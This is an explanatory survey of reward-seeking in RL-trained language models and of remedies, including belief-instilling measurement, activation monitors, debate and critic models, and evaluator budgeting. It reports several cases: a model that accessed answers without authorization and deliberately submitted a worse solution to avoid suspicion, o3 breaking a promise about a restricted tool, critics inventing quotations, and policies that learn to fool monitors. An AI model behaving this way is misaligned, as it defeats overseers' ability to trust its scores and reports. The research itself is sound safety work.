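The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the two aims lead to different behavior. For example, moving the coin around during training would have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". But this may not work if the unwanted aim is to get a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model, which in training is the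 evaluator. If the developer adds new situations and grades them correctly, a reward-seeking model that predicts the grades well will behave correctly there too, so training will have no bad behavior to penalize.

A perfect evaluator helps with part of this problem. Suppose the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior on 2 percent of prompts. A policy that does what its developers intend loses reward on those prompts, while a reward-seeking policy doesn't, so training favors the reward-seeking policy. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the two policies earn the same reward. Which one training produces then depends on something else, such as which way of behaving was more common at the start.

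Policies that score equally in training can behave differently once nobody is grading them. A model whose goal is to help users still has a reason to help them, but a reward-seeking model no longer has a reward to pursue, and nobody can tell from its training scores what it will do next.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader to find out how much the model's behavior depends on the grader. They wrote synthetic news articles, papers and textbooks that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned the model on them. They avoided putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized such a setup as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

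They fine-tuned two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader rewards some feature of code, such as a compact way of writing loops, while another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader likes it − rate when the other authority likes it.

If one copy uses the feature 70 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents could make a feature more common just by mentioning it often. Setting the grader against another authority largely removes this effect from the gap, because the effect appears in both copies.

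The main tests used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over users and developers tended to grow during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the later snapshots had simply become better at absorbing documents.

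*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often a model broke a promise in a test of honesty. In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
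| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, but honesty that depends on what the grader rewards may not last once the grading stops.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to favor a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favored party each time. In a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit its graders, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed much less in a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

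These results don't show how common reward-seeking is. The o3 snapshots came from a single training run, and the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. Nobody has rerun o3's training with a perfect grader, so it isn't known how much of the increase came from grading mistakes.

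### What decides which motive wins

If scores can't separate two motives, the rest of the training setup has to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* studies how a trait can spread without earning any reward itself, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If an update multiplies each output's probability by a weight and then rescales the total to 1, the equation gives

change in the trait's share = covariance of weight and trait / average weight.

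An evaluator that scores every output correctly can still make a trait more common if outputs with that trait tend to be better. Suppose 20 percent of outputs show the trait, and an update gives them a weight of 1.2 and the rest a weight of 1 because of that difference in quality. The trait's share rises to 23.1 percent after one update and 61 percent after ten. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a separate trait rose or fell depending on whether it went along with quality.

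A perfect evaluator could still strengthen a bad motive. If thinking about the grader helps a model find correct answers, rewarding correct answers will make the model think about the grader more often.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. Such strategies are reinforced throughout training, while a habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there and gets a smaller share of the training as more environments are added.

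*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

If this holds for real models, developers face a trade-off. More varied problems are the natural way to reduce memorization, but they may also favor reward-seeking. A better evaluator wouldn't remove this trade-off, because both effects come from the prompts.

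Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives related to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A test for one of these motives could miss the others.

Developers may be able to influence motives more directly through the content of the training material. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

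Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits. Even if an evaluator had graded every case perfectly, the improvement might still have stayed narrow. Training material about advising other people or about the reasons for good behavior carried over best. The experiments show that good behavior spread further with this material, but not that the models acquired better motives.

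### Could a better overseer inspect the motive?

The proof that scores can't separate two identical policies doesn't apply to an overseer that sees more than the outputs. A natural objection is therefore that a sufficiently capable overseer would read the model's reasoning or examine its internal activity, and could then tell a helpful model from one that was only seeking reward.

Reading a model's reasoning does sometimes reveal cheating that its submitted solution alone would not. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

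But models don't always write down what drives their behavior. On tests for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases and acted to score well with it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of cases, then, the model did what the grader would reward without mentioning the grader. Written reasoning also often doesn't match the final action.

Internal activity might reveal more. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. The monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. That awareness doesn't establish a motive, however, because a model can know it is being graded and still be trying to help the user.

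To infer a model's motive, and not just its awareness, an overseer needs evidence about what the model would do if its beliefs were different. Højmark and colleagues got this evidence by fine-tuning copies of the model, which requires access to its weights and many test runs. This method can show that a snapshot of the model tends to follow its grader, but it can't score a single answer during training. The overseer also needs models with known motives to test its methods on, but a model deliberately trained to please its grader may differ internally from one that learned to do so by itself.

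Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but that translating internal activity into text is more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team says that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

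Even with a reliable tool, the developer must decide whether to include its verdict in the reward. If the verdict is included, the policy can learn to produce whatever internal activity the tool classifies as harmless, just as it learns to write answers that a judge accepts. If the developer uses the verdict only to reject finished models, the policy isn't trained directly against the tool. But a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is still selecting for models that pass, and some will pass because of the tool's mistakes.

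## When does adding a critic help more than a stronger judge?

In one of Wang's runs, a judge with 7 billion parameters overlooked a simple addition error. A larger judge might have caught it. Alternatively, a second model could point out the mistake to the same judge, which would then only have to check one addition instead of searching the whole solution for errors.

If the critic is the policy itself with a different prompt, it should become more helpful as the policy improves, because a policy that makes subtler mistakes may also be able to find subtler ones. This matters most to developers of frontier models, who have no stronger judge to switch to once the policy is their most capable model.

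### Debate and critique models

The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one model states how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, which is about a million. A judge who can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime can't check the total directly, but can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range and check that they add up to it. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and an opposing model says which. After 20 rounds of halving, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. This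 lets the judge settle a question that was far too big to answer alone, provided that the opponent picked a half with a wrong count each time.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. A frozen judge that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When two opponents chose the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9 percent of the time. The researchers expected debate to need a judge above some threshold of ability, beyond which only the debaters' ability would limit the result. They didn't know whether people are above that threshold.

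A critique model is simpler because it only has to point out what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people who read model-written critiques of a summary spotted about 50 percent more flaws. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to critique, but they were also better at critiquing their own summaries. However, the models could often tell that an answer was flawed but couldn't explain the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as they got bigger.

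In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which bugs to look for. The trained critic caught more of these bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers roughly extrapolated that a critic without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to do as well. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more of these false reports.

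These experiments tested whether critiques help a person judge. They did not train a policy against the resulting judgments, which would reward the policy for exploiting whatever the judge and critic both miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. That judge obviously needs help, but it is less obvious that a critic can help a judge who already has the whole problem and solution.

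### Training a solver and its critic together

Kenton and colleagues tested this on hard competition-style math. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was the policy and wrote both the solutions and the critiques, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The two roles split the judge's votes, so the solver gets a share r and the critic gets 1 − r. They used roughly half of each training batch to train the policy to solve and the rest to train it to criticize.

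The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.63. If the policy's wrong answers become more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.94 while the MCC falls to 0.29.

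In the runs with the judge alone, reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. With the critic, reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and mostly stayed there. The policy no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

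With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.74 percent, between the peaks already given for the judge alone (72.63) and for true answers (77.30). The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45 percent

of the distance to training on true answers. This is a ratio of two small differences, so it is fragile. If the peak with the critic had been one point lower or higher, the figure would have been 24 or 67 percent. The stable accuracy after the peak matters more to a developer who has no answer key.

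Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. With this judge alone, the policy began reward hacking sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique. With the normal judge, the reply added nothing.

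This is the experiment's closest comparison between adding a critic and using a better judge. One more round of debate made up for most of what the judge lost by having less room to think. But the weaker judge was the same model as the stronger one, so the result may not hold for a judge that lacks the knowledge to follow the argument.

The debates were less encouraging than the accuracy results. Under the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals. The solver's replies were just as emphatic. The judge still somehow focused more on the mathematics when it could read the solver's reply.

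### What it takes to keep the critic useful

The critic is rewarded for any rejection, even of a correct solution. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. To prevent this, the researchers penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and the critic could still occasionally dominate at that limit.

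A short calculation shows when such a critic improves the judge. Suppose that the judge alone accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f. The critic talks it out of a share b of the right answers it would have accepted and a share h of the wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates is then

J = τ(1 − b) − f(1 − h),

which is larger than before only if f × h is greater than τ × b. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

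| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Weak judge, critic that mostly finds real errors (h = 0.6, b = 0.1) | 81% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Weak judge, critic that mostly bluffs (h = 0.8, b = 0.7) | 27% | 12% | 0.15 |
| Strong judge alone | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Strong judge, critic that mostly finds real errors (h = 0.6, b = 0.1) | 86% | 2% | 0.84 |

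The critic that nearly doubles J for the weak judge slightly lowers it for the strong one, which accepts so few wrong answers that the critic has little to correct. The real loss might be smaller, because a strong judge would probably also be harder to mislead with empty objections. A critic therefore helps most when the judge accepts many wrong answers but can still tell a real objection from an empty one.

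Training with a critic is also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch went toward improving the solutions. They could not avoid this slowdown by using a ready-made critic, because frozen critics did no better than the judge alone in preliminary runs.

Simpler changes to the judge's input did not work either. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking, because the judge preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Asking the policy to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

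### When the critic fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment from the same year. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote both solutions and critiques for competition math problems, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged them. The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended between the levels reached with the judge alone and with true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected right answers, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it first wrote that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

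The third row of the table suggests why accuracy kept rising while the judge got worse. A judge that rejects most right answers can still reject an even larger share of wrong ones, and in Rad and colleagues' theory a policy keeps improving as long as J is positive. With the judge alone, reward hacking means that wrong answers earn reward. A critic that bluffs instead makes right answers lose reward, which slows the policy down but doesn't train it to give wrong answers. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, all the scores would be equal and learning would stop.

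The same experiment included a stronger judge, the 30-billion-parameter model itself. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and all the runs with this judge reached similar accuracy with or without a critic, so the critic was unnecessary on those problems. The critic gradually learned to mislead this judge too, but more slowly. All these results come from a single random seed.

The length of the critiques may help explain why the critic made the judge worse here but not in Kenton and colleagues' main runs with Gemini. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens in a turn, several times the longest limit that worked for Gemini. The Llama judge was also much weaker, and the Gemini critic made similar bluffs when its own judge was weakened. The critic's reward can't explain the difference, because it was adversarial in both cases. Speaking last can't fully explain it either, because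 the critic also spoke last in the Gemini runs.

Kenton and colleagues emphasize a third difference, which is that the Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems. They think this is why the experimenters restricted how long it could reason. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and gets most of its reward by attacking correct solutions. The experiments differ in all three ways, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

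### Critics without training

A third experiment, also from 2026, used best-of-n selection as a less compute-intensive substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored the solutions. On programming problems, accuracy fell when solutions were selected by the judge's score alone. Showing the judge an ordinary critique of each solution prevented the drop. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten made almost no difference.

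Selection applies far less pressure than training, which may explain why this result differs from the finding that frozen critics were useless. By the formula given earlier, picking the best of ten moves a policy only 1.4 nats. Selection also treats each problem separately, so the solver can't learn over thousands of attempts what a fixed critic overlooks. After enough training, a frozen critic and a frozen judge may amount to one frozen evaluator that the solver can exploit, whereas a critic that trains alongside the solver keeps changing. This explanation is tentative because the selection experiment covered only 28 problems in its main tests and the frozen-critic runs were preliminary.

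*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an untrained critic improves a judge's verdicts. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as the critic, examining the solution and agreeing or disagreeing with it. The gain from adding the critic is measured in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

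| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
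| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (within noise) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (within noise) | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped only in pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The stronger model's lead at solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since the last pairing had a larger lead than the first and gained nothing. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the judges also stopped doing their own checking when a critic was present and mostly summarized what it had said. Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. Both parts of the condition failed together, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would be enough.

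Where the critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. In the table of invented numbers, this corresponds to a high h and a b near zero. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and extra rounds of argument made no difference to the verdicts.

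One objection to this experiment is that an untrained critic is free to agree with a solution, so it acts more like a second judge than an opponent, and its verdict alone is evidence. If it disagrees with 80 percent of wrong solutions and 20 percent of right ones, its disagreement makes the odds that a solution is wrong four times as high. A trained critic that attacks every solution provides no such evidence, so the judge has to rely on the content of the attack. The result from untrained critics may therefore not hold once training rewards critics for getting solutions rejected.

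The condition could also change during training. Kenton and colleagues' policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. Testing the critic before training might have suggested that it wouldn't help, even though it did help once both roles had improved. They didn't report the critic's accuracy over the run, so this is a guess.

People may make better use of a debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate, but didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell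 from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

The comparison favors people somewhat. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so people had far more to correct than models that were already right 85 percent of the time. The debaters also had to defend assigned sides, so one of them had no honest case to make. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a debate that helps a person will also help the AI judge that replaces the person in a training loop.

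### What a critic changes

A critic changes the information the judge receives but not the judge's ability to evaluate it. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues saw a gain, the judge's verdicts were within three points of the critic's own, so the judge could benefit from what the critic knew but didn't go beyond it.

In a training loop, the critic and the policy are the same model, so if the critic were also the judge, it could raise its reward by grading its own solutions more leniently. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, although the policy can still find its weaknesses. Giving the critic a reward of 1 − r trains it to look for mistakes in the solutions. If the developer has a separate model that is both more accurate and trustworthy, using it as the judge is simpler, and the Qwen experiment suggests that a critic may then add little.

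The judge's limits show most clearly in a side experiment in which Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

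Critics may be less helpful in math than in other tasks. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after confirming the critic's objection, the judge might have to solve the problem itself, as in the commit-first judging described earlier. A critic should be more useful when the task is to judge the reasoning as well as the result, because confirming one serious error could settle the verdict. But this works only if the judge can tell a serious error from a trivial one, and no answer key exists to check whether it can.

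## How should effort be divided between the evaluator and the rest of training?

A developer with money left after a training run can spend it on a better evaluator or on more training against the current one. Four tests, run in order, help the developer choose. They all need a trusted measure of quality that is not used in training, even if it covers only a few thousand prompts.

### Four tests

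A developer can start by swapping in a better evaluator while keeping the starting policy, prompts, optimizer and number of steps the same. The replacement can be too expensive for a full run, since this test is only meant to show whether evaluator quality matters. The comparison should cover several checkpoints, including one near the planned end, because two evaluators that look equally good early in a run can produce very different policies later.

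The next step is to go back to the original evaluator and train for longer, or with a weaker KL penalty. If the gold reward keeps rising, more optimization helps. If it levels off or falls while the evaluator's own score keeps rising, more optimization is useless or harmful.

The next step is a control run that uses ground-truth rewards on prompts with checkable answers. Its improvement over the ordinary run is roughly the most that a better judge of final answers could add. A run with random rewards is also useful, because some Qwen models improve with almost any reward.

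Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran both controls. They trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters on math problems, using a 26-billion-parameter judge that their company had built to give calibrated probabilities. (If a calibrated judge gives many answers a 70 percent chance of being right, about 70 percent of them are.)

| Reward | Accuracy on new problems after 100 steps |
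|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Company's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The 95 percent interval for the answer key's lead over the company's judge runs from −1.5 to 1.75 points, so a perfect evaluator would have added little to this run. The result depended somewhat on how hard the problems were. When the policy trained only on problems it mostly failed, it reached 75.3 percent with the answer key and 74.1 percent with the judge. That gap is within the noise, but the judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average 28 percent chance of being right when only 17 percent were. The control should therefore use problems about as hard as the ones that matter.

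Some effort should also go to measuring the evaluator's false-positive rate and the reward variance on the current policy's outputs throughout training. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs, 57 percent of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the policy could learn nothing from them even if the judge ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. They think this is why their judge's better rankings only partly translated into a better policy.

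| Better evaluator | Longer training | Ground-truth control | What limits the run | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Doesn't help, or hurts | Does clearly better | Evaluator | Improve the evaluator, and stop earlier until then |
| Doesn't help | Helps | Does about as well | Optimization | Train longer, sample more answers or loosen the KL penalty |
| Helps | Helps | Does better | Both | Buy whichever improvement is cheaper |
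| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Does clearly better | Errors that both evaluators share | Give the evaluator tools, reference answers or outside labels |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't improve either | Policy or prompts | Change the prompts, or teach the missing skill first |

The on-policy measurements help confirm the diagnosis. A rising false-positive rate suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the evaluator. Low reward variance suggests that the prompts are too easy or too hard, or that the evaluator gives different answers nearly the same score.

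### An invented case

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to answer technical questions. It starts at 50 percent accuracy on 2,000 held-out questions with known answers. The current judge has 8 billion parameters, and the developer is considering one with 70 billion. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Steps | Accuracy with small judge | Accuracy with large judge | Accuracy with answer key | Wrong answers the small judge accepts |
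|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| 800 | 66% | 68% | 70% | 40% |
| 1,200 | 62% | 72% | 75% | 60% |

A run with random rewards stays at about 50 percent, so the gains come from the judges. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two runs is about 3 points, so the judges are statistically tied at step 400. Training for 400 more steps with the small judge adds 6 points, which means optimization limits the run at that stage.

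By step 1,200, the evaluator is what limits the results. Longer training with the small judge has lowered the score by 4 points, and training with the large judge scores 10 points higher. Training with the answer key scores only 3 points above training with the large judge, so an even better judge wouldn't add much.

The small judge's own scores would have hidden the decline. If it accepts 95 percent of right answers at each of the three checkpoints, the share of all answers it accepts rises from 67 to 76 to 82 percent.

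Now suppose that every 400 steps cost $10,000 for the policy, plus $5,000 for the small judge or $40,000 for the large one. Stopping at step 800 with the small judge costs $30,000 and gives 66 percent accuracy. Using the large judge for all 1,200 steps costs $150,000 and gives 72 percent. The developer then tries switching from the small judge to the large one at step 800, which costs $80,000 and gives 71 percent. This third plan is the best value, because one more point of accuracy would cost another $70,000 and is too small to distinguish from noise.

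The developer still has to check the judge on prompts without known answers, because it can be much less reliable on them. Among the answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated more than 90 percent likely to be right, 87 percent of the math answers were right but only 74 percent of the programs were. Having experts grade a few hundred answers to the prompts without known answers would reveal a gap that large.

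### What a larger judge costs

Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and another four to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours each for the policy and the judge. They didn't try reasoning judges above 8 billion parameters because of the cost.

Pairwise judging took about six times as long as scoring each answer separately on the same hardware. Eight answers to a prompt need eight separate scores but form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. A developer who switches to pairwise judging may therefore have to give up much of the training that the better verdicts were supposed to improve.

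A judge doesn't have to generate text, though. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge computed its probability from the model's internal state in a single pass, and each run needed one GPU for the policy and one for the judge. Half of the hardware still went to the evaluator, so it is worth looking for ways to improve an evaluator with less compute.

### Retraining the evaluator during the run

A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the evaluator was trained on. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the evaluator as a remedy over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labeled pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold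 model had 7 billion.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Part of this gain came from fresh labels, since reward models trained only on the newest batch also did much better than the first reward model. Pooling labels from all rounds worked best. Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

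Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The developer in the invented case should therefore switch judges before accuracy falls.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step. The training used math problems with known answers, which the reward model received as input. A rule-based checker picked a right solution, another model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original higher. The checker was a good source of right answers because it rarely accepted wrong ones (in a test, 15 of the 360 answers it accepted were wrong), although it missed over a third of the right ones.

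| Reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average accuracy on five math tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% |

The updated reward model scored about 89.7 percent on a static test throughout training. The fixed one had scored 89.4 percent, yet training with it ruined the policy. However, the updated reward model beat the rules alone by only half a point, so this method is most useful where rules can confirm some right answers but too few to train on.

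The new labels also have to come from outside the training loop. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied an image generator that judged its own pictures. As the generator's policy changed, the correlation between a frozen copy of the judge and a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels raised the correlation only briefly, and each peak was lower than the last, falling from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

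On a standard test of whether pictures match their prompts, the generator started at 49.5 percent. Training lowered that to 44.9 without outside scores, but raised it to 54.4 with outside scores for one picture in 16. A separate judge that scored every picture raised it to 56.0, but each training step took 10.4 seconds instead of 2.6. Chen and Pan's full method reached 60.2 percent at 2.9 seconds per step. It also had the internal judge score noisy versions of each picture, and it used the outside checks on the pictures whose internal scores had drifted most.

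*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes an update at every step that takes less compute. It treats the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the better and worse of a pair. This could keep the reward model up to date with the policy's current style, but if the model overrates a kind of bad answer, training on its own rankings won't correct the error.

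The evaluator may keep needing fresh data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system in which each new batch of preferences improved the reward model on that batch but did little for earlier ones. A repair can also become less effective as training continues. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a corrected reward function trained good policies at first, but performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

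### Stopping early

Stopping training at the peak requires nothing extra and avoids the damage that further training would do. However, it can't raise the peak, and the developer has to find where the peak is.

The starting policy gives little indication of when reward hacking will begin. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the onset varied widely between training recipes that began with the same policy, and that it can vary between repeated runs of one recipe. A policy that rarely hacks at first can discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The KL-budget rule from Aouad and colleagues doesn't help either, because it can't set the initial budget.

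A sudden jump in reward is one warning sign that is easy to check for. The score from Hong and colleagues' fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120, just as accuracy collapsed. But many policies exploit their evaluators gradually, so a smooth reward curve doesn't rule out exploitation.

The dependable method is to test checkpoints against trusted labels, but detecting small declines takes many labels. If accuracy falls from 66 to 63 percent between two checkpoints, a developer needs about 4,000 labeled answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. Reusing the same questions lowers that number somewhat. Labeling is cheap with an answer key, but with expert graders it could cost more than a better judge.

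*EvalStop* (2026) automatically stops a training run when its scores on separate evaluations deteriorate. In simulation, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, and it stopped only 1.5 percent of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levels off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or missed many more bad ones. Nobody has yet validated the method on real training runs, and its reliability depends on the quality of the separate evaluations. The remedies tested in *Countdown-Code* (2026), including penalizing detected hacks and filtering them out of earlier training data, similarly all needed some access to the true reward or to information about which answers were hacks.

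### Giving the evaluator more to work with

Giving an evaluator more information can help more than making it larger. Hong and colleagues' reward model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters but sees the reference answer, was right on 89 percent of the math items in a test of answer checking. General reward models of up to 8 billion parameters that didn't see the reference were right on 47 to 53 percent. This comparison exaggerates how much the reference helps, because the general models learned to predict preferences instead of correctness. Suitable training data mattered too, since the small model also beat a 9-billion-parameter checker that did see the reference and scored 84 percent.

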